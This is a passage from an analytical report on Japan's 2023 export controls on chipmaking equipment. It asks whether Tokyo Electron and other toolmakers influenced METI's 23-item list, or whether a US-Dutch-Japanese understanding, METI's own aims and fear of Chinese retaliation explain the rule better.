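Even the figures for legal sales need careful reading. Besides new machines, Tokyo Electron's figures include spare parts, repairs, upgrades and used equipment, which together made up 21% of its worldwide sales in the year to March 2023. A toolmaker can earn money this way for years from machines it sold before the controls. Tokyo Electron also classifies sales by the customer's location, so equipment for a foreign-owned plant in China probably counts as a sale to China.

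A sale to China also doesn't necessarily mean that the rule failed to cover the machine, because METI can license exports of listed equipment. High sales could mean that METI listed too few machines, or that it listed the right ones and approved most applications. The longer list that some critics want would address only the first problem. Only METI's licence decisions could show which explanation is correct, and METI does not publish them.

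A better test would take each of the 23 items separately and compare sales of listed machines with sales of similar unlisted ones, in China and elsewhere, before and after July 2023. If sales of listed machines to China collapsed while sales of the unlisted ones continued to grow, the rule would have restricted the sales it was aimed at. If Chinese factories switched to machines just below METI's thresholds and made the same chips, the thresholds were too loose. The companies hold most of this information but have commercial reasons to keep it private.

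Even that test would not show who decided which tools to control. Screen's sales of wet cleaners that do not use silylation, for example, would be the same whether a toolmaker had persuaded METI to leave them out in 2023 or officials had never intended to control them.

With a trillion yen of annual sales to China at stake, Tokyo Electron had a strong motive to influence where METI set its thresholds. But METI had its own reasons to protect much of that trade.

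## Do other explanations account better for the design and timing?

An understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands explains the contents of the 2023 list better than lobbying does. In October 2023 the United States listed a counterpart to each of Japan's 23 items, often with identical thresholds. But the American text lacks several narrowing definitions that METI put in its circular, so those probably originated in Japan. Companies had more room to influence these definitions than the list itself.

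### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations could account for the rule without any lobbying.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| METI protected its companies | Gaps where Japanese firms sell most to China; looser terms than in the US and Dutch rules; a late start |
| METI carried out an agreed list | The same entries and thresholds in partner countries; few changes to the list after public comment |
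| METI followed its own security and industrial aims | Ideas that predate the US request; controls that continue when US pressure eases |
| METI feared Chinese retaliation or a trade-law case | No mention of China; little publicity; lighter controls on what China buys most |

More than one explanation can be true. METI could have taken the entries from an agreement and then chosen the licensing terms itself.

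### Japan's list and the American lists

The US rule of October 2022 created a category of eleven types of chipmaking equipment, all for deposition. CISTEC had matched a single Japanese entry to over 95% of this category. In METI's final ordinance, that entry has ten parts, which correspond to ten of the eleven American types. Japan's other 22 items had no counterpart in the category.

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written shortly before METI published its draft, stated that no foreign substitute existed for the American technology in these eleven types. If so, Japan was largely restricting machines that its companies did not yet sell. A promise not to backfill explains that well, unlike a wish to protect toolmakers or a purely Japanese security concern. People with knowledge of the deal told CSIS that it included such a promise, along with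 limits on advanced lithography equipment. However, some American companies disputed the claim that no substitutes existed, telling their government that buyers could get several of the listed tools from foreign suppliers.

The United States then adopted the Japanese items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) contains a close counterpart to each of the 23 Japanese items, including wet cleaning. Japan, in turn, already controlled essentially every type of machine that the Bureau newly listed. CISTEC said that the United States added Japanese and Dutch items because cooperation among the three countries required it.

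| Equipment | Japan, May 2023 | United States, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Directional dry etching | Gas valves faster than 300 milliseconds; at least 20 temperature zones | Same |
| Epitaxy | Operates at 685°C or below | Same |
| Carbon hard masks | Over 100 nanometres thick; stress below 450 megapascals | Same |
| Metals that set a transistor's switching voltage | Source vessel runs above 45°C | Above 30°C |
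| Immersion scanners | Resolution of 45 nanometres or less | Same, with overlay of 2.4 nanometres or less |
| Single-wafer wet cleaning | Drying after surface modification, which means silylation | "Surface modification drying", with no definition |
| Films of silicon and carbon | Only for the side walls of transistor gates | No such limit |

Independent drafters would not have arrived at 685°C and 450 megapascals by chance. Either the Bureau worked from Japan's published rule, or the governments had shared a text earlier.

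The definitions suggest that the two countries drew on an earlier shared text. Both measure etching selectivity on material with at least 30% germanium, and METI's March draft already explained how to measure it. After the public comments, METI probably added four definitions covering silylation, dry cleaning chambers, mask defects and pellicles. The American entries lack all four, though officials translating Japan's final rules would have seen them. The Bureau may have seen these definitions and rejected them, so their absence doesn't prove that there was an earlier shared text.

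In April 2023, CISTEC asked METI to clarify two phrases, "stress" and "inert gas environment". METI kept both in the ordinance and put its clarifications in the circular. Both phrases also appear in the American rule without further explanation. This supports the same reading, since an agreed text would give METI a reason to leave the ordinance unchanged.

The Bureau also moved its equipment controls into an existing category because it expected the international regimes to adopt them. METI had announced in March that it would seek adoption by the regimes. CSIS's sources preferred to call the deal an "understanding" because some details remained open, which is consistent with the differences in the table.

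An agreed list does not show who proposed each item. Japan published the entries on etching, cleaning and annealing more than six months before the United States did. Japanese officials may have asked their own companies about machines those companies knew well, then suggested them for the list. If so, the agreement would have put industry's advice into all three countries' rules.

### Did METI protect its companies?

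Immersion scanners offer a good test because the Japanese and Dutch governments controlled different sets of machines. Japan's rule covered every scanner that met the resolution formula. The Dutch rule left out some less accurate machines, according to CISTEC. METI could have helped Nikon by adding an overlay limit, as CISTEC asked in April 2023, but it did not that year.

The broad entry still had an advantage for Nikon. A foreign machine normally falls under US re-export rules only if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value. In October 2023 the Bureau cut this threshold to zero for scanners with an overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres bound for advanced chip production. Even a tiny American part could then bring the machine under US rules. The Bureau exempted scanners exported from a country that already controlled them, which at the time meant only Japan, according to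 Covington's *US Expands October 7 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023).

A wide Japanese control could therefore shield a company from American law, while the narrower Dutch control exposed ASML to it. CISTEC thought this had made conditions equal between the countries, but it called the method extreme and worried about the precedent. METI may not have foreseen the benefit in March 2023. Still, a strict rule can help companies, so it does not prove that officials ignored their interests.

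The deposition entry contains two small signs that Japan narrowed it before the draft. Japan omitted the one remaining American type, which covered machines that put a cobalt layer of 10 nanometres or less on top of copper or cobalt wiring. A commenter later told the Bureau that chipmakers had long used such machines for older chips, including those at 65 nanometres, and the Bureau dropped the entry in October 2023. Japan also covered machines "designed" for a process, while several American entries covered any machine "capable of" it. The Bureau later switched to "designed" because the older phrase could cover equipment for legacy chips.

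METI's draft thus avoided two problems that the United States took another half-year to correct. Japanese toolmakers could have pointed them out during METI's hearings in late 2022. Ulvac, for example, sells machines that deposit metal by that physical method. But American officials could also have passed on what American companies were telling them, and "designed" is a common word in Japanese control lists.

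The definitions in the circular are better evidence of protection, because they make Japan's wording narrower than the American wording for the same equipment. CISTEC had not asked for the limit on silicon and carbon films. The American rule lacks it, which suggests that it did not come from the shared text either. The Bureau narrowed its own version differently, by limiting one of its two entries for these films to furnaces that hold a vertical stack of wafers and feed in gases through separate injectors. Kokusai Electric and Tokyo Electron would be the obvious Japanese companies to consult about such machines, but there is no evidence that METI consulted them.

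Japan also had a reason to word its controls more narrowly that did not depend on lobbying. The new American entries require a licence only for exports to Macau and a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, while Japan's apply to every destination. A broadly worded entry would therefore have required Japanese exporters to seek more licences even for sales to Taiwan or the United States, and METI would have received the extra applications.

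Protection explains the timing less convincingly. Japan's list took effect on 23 July 2023, almost four months before the matching American entries did on 17 November. American companies could not sell freely to advanced Chinese factories in the meantime, because the US end-use control already restricted those sales. But a ministry trying to give its companies more time could have waited for the United States to list the same machines.

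Light enforcement could protect companies even under a strict control list. An October 2024 analysis in the online magazine Domino Theory cites a study by Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, which found that Japanese export restrictions tend not to reduce the country's exports, while American restrictions that reach Japan through the foreign direct product rule do. The analysis acknowledges that this does not prove lax enforcement.

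### METI's own aims

Some of the rule's main features match ideas that Japanese officials held before Washington asked for help. In 2021, the advisory subcommittee had recommended controls by small groups of countries that hold the technology, and METI already preferred to list goods without naming a target country. A METI official told Reuters that the American approach caused "an odd discomfort", according to Domino Theory. The official said "all you need to do is control the item".

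Other governments were moving in a similar direction. METI's *Trends in export and investment control policies by major countries* records that Spain, France and the United Kingdom introduced controls on emerging technologies between June 2023 and April 2024 without waiting for the international regimes. None of these countries had toolmakers comparable to Japan's, so governments evidently had reasons to act that did not depend on having such an industry.

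Japan's policy also continued after the change of government in Washington. METI published its 2025 equipment draft, which CSIS translated, eleven days after Donald Trump returned to office, without waiting to find out whether the new administration still wanted the controls. This is consistent with METI pursuing its own policy, although it may also have been keeping a promise to the previous administration.

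These aims explain why Japan used a list, covered all destinations and sought wider adoption, but they do not explain the detailed entries. If the ministry had chosen targets only for Japanese purposes, it would have had little reason to copy ten types of deposition equipment from the American controls, some of which Japanese companies may not have sold.

### Retaliation and trade law

Fear of China explains how governments presented the controls better than it explains what they restricted. Governments kept the January deal secret to avoid provoking Beijing, and the same motive would explain why METI described the rule as Japan's own measure. Acknowledging a common list would have undercut the secrecy.

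METI listed immersion scanners and deposition tools that Chinese factories were already buying, which it would probably have avoided if fear of Chinese retaliation had determined the list's contents. The rule's neutral wording also may not have prevented retaliation. China introduced export controls on gallium and germanium in August 2023, just after Japan's rule took effect. Domino Theory treats these controls as a response to the American, Dutch and Japanese measures, though Beijing gave national security as its reason.

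Later decisions fit the explanation better. In September 2024, Japan's controls on quantum computers and new transistor technology received almost no press coverage, while very similar American controls received a great deal. Domino Theory predicted that Japan would make any further changes gradually and as quietly as it could. It also reported that the United States had persuaded the Netherlands to regulate the servicing of chip equipment, the step Japan had not taken when Chinese officials were threatening retaliation.

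METI has meanwhile kept talking to Beijing. In September 2025 the two governments held their fifth export control dialogue, where officials explained their rules and answered questions from Japanese and Chinese companies, according to WorldECR's *Japan, China discuss export controls* (2025).

Trade law had a smaller effect on the design. CISTEC's *米国による対中輸出規制の著しい強化（22.10.7）のその関連動向* (2022) records that China had challenged the American controls at the World Trade Organization by late December 2022. METI therefore knew a case against Japan was possible. A rule that covers all destinations and allows case-by-case approval is easier to defend than an embargo on one country.

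But METI kept the easier licensing for 42 destinations, which gave Chinese business groups their main legal argument. If METI had worried above all about losing a case, it would have removed or at least reduced that difference. Still, it had some interest in keeping its own controls defensible, since it has suggested monitoring whether China's mineral controls comply with WTO rules.

### ASML and the American toolmakers

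Outsiders can follow company influence more easily in the Netherlands and the United States than in Japan. When the Dutch government announced its plans on 8 March 2023, ASML said the same day that it expected the control to cover its NXT:2000i scanner and later models, not all immersion machines, and to have no material effect on its financial outlook. No known statement by a Japanese toolmaker from that spring is as specific about METI's draft.

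The final Dutch limit left out older immersion scanners that ASML still sold. ASML's statement does not show that the company obtained this limit, and a notice to investors is not lobbying. But the statement lets outsiders compare what the company expected with what the government later did. The comparison is simpler than in Japan because ASML is the only large Dutch scanner maker, so a Dutch scanner threshold in practice covers one company's products. Japan's 23 items affect several companies with different interests.

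American lobbying leaves a much fuller record. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 relevant comments on its October 2022 rule and answered them under 63 topics. These are some of the results:

| Request | The Bureau's response |
|---|---|
| Remove the entry on thin cobalt layers | Removed it, citing feedback from industry |
| Add machines that plate cobalt without an electric current | Added them |
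| Narrow the end-use control on making chip equipment in China | Limited it to goods on the US control list and gave US and allied companies a temporary exemption |
| Publish a list of China's advanced chip factories | Preferred naming buyers where possible, but told exporters to keep making their own checks |
| Wait for allies before imposing controls | Refused, citing urgent security needs |

The request on cobalt plating would have widened the control. The commenter complained that the existing entry did not cover an alternative process and that foreign manufacturers could supply some of the equipment. Companies sometimes lobby for tighter rules, particularly when a gap in a rule helps their competitors.

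The request for a list of factories resembles CISTEC's request for a list of buyers. American exporters complained that they spent many hours investigating customers and that two companies could reach different conclusions about the same factory. They got a sympathetic answer and a promise of more names over time.

The American system lets readers connect a request to a change in the rules. The Bureau posts comments online, apart from passages that companies mark as confidential, and explains which arguments it accepted. In METI's published replies on the 2025 catch-all control, by contrast, the respondents are anonymous. The American record is also limited, because the Bureau's rule refers only to "a commenter", so readers must search the comments for the company, and the consultation does not record private meetings.

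American companies also influenced what Washington asked of Japan. In April 2023 CISTEC feared that Congress would adopt these companies' view that Japanese and Dutch firms were taking their business in China. A year later, in a survey of US policy, CISTEC (2024) described American industry's discontent as the background to demands for tighter controls. Some of the corporate pressure on METI may therefore have come, through the US government, from Japanese toolmakers' American competitors.

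### What analysts conclude

Sojun Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes closest to describing Japanese companies as holding back the controls. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) writes that the United States persuaded Japan to restrict chip equipment exports in 2023 and that the decision was controversial in Tokyo. Some policymakers and industry leaders feared it would provoke Beijing and harm firms that relied on Chinese customers. Park argues that Washington should acknowledge and offset such costs if it wants allies to keep cooperating. In this account, industry's worries make cooperation harder to sustain but did not stop Japan from acting.

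Other analysts see companies as following the state. A policy brief from Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, predicts that any economic security guidelines METI publishes will become the standard for business, because Japanese companies tend to cooperate with the authorities. The brief is about a planned voluntary code of conduct. It shows how companies may respond to METI's decisions, but not how they behave while METI is making them.

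A later Pacific Forum brief is more critical of the relationship. In official documents, the government asks companies to supply information without specifying what it will share in return, and in guidelines from November 2025, METI advises them to consult the ministry about preventing leaks. The brief argues that this lack of reciprocity limits trust. The lack of reciprocity also makes early lobbying harder, since a company cannot object to a control that officials have not told it about.

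The political scientist Gregory Noble offers a third view in *Japan's New Industrial Policy*, which describes a government trying to make Japanese firms more competitive to strengthen economic security, especially as China has become a threat. If the state needs strong companies for its own purposes, officials and toolmakers will often want the same thing, and an outcome that suits industry is not necessarily a concession to it.

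These accounts can be reconciled, because companies can worry about a policy and comply with it while the government still looks after their interests. None of the four works traces a particular entry in the 23-item rule to a company, so they are more useful for judging the general relationship between government and industry than for explaining METI's choices in 2023.

### Why a successful request may leave no trace

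The draft and the comments don't show why METI left out the cobalt entry. A toolmaker could have told METI in November 2022 that the American entry also covered old machines. METI's own engineers could also have noticed the mistake, or an American official could have mentioned it. In each case, the draft would have appeared without the entry, and CISTEC would have had nothing to object to in April.

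Public comments therefore over-represent requests that companies had not made earlier or that METI had already refused. A tally of what CISTEC won and lost in April 2023 could understate industry's influence, because METI may have granted the easiest requests before the consultation. But a request's absence from the comments is not evidence that METI had granted it, since the absence is just as consistent with no company having asked.

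Shared aims make the problem worse, because narrowing an entry to spare legacy equipment serves both METI's purpose and the toolmakers'. Disagreements are more informative, but companies that depend on METI for licences may not ask for things they expect it to refuse.

An early version of the list would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. If METI's list included the cobalt entry before the November 2022 hearings but not after them, the case for company influence would be much stronger. If the entry disappeared only after a meeting with American officials, the three-country negotiation would be the more likely cause.
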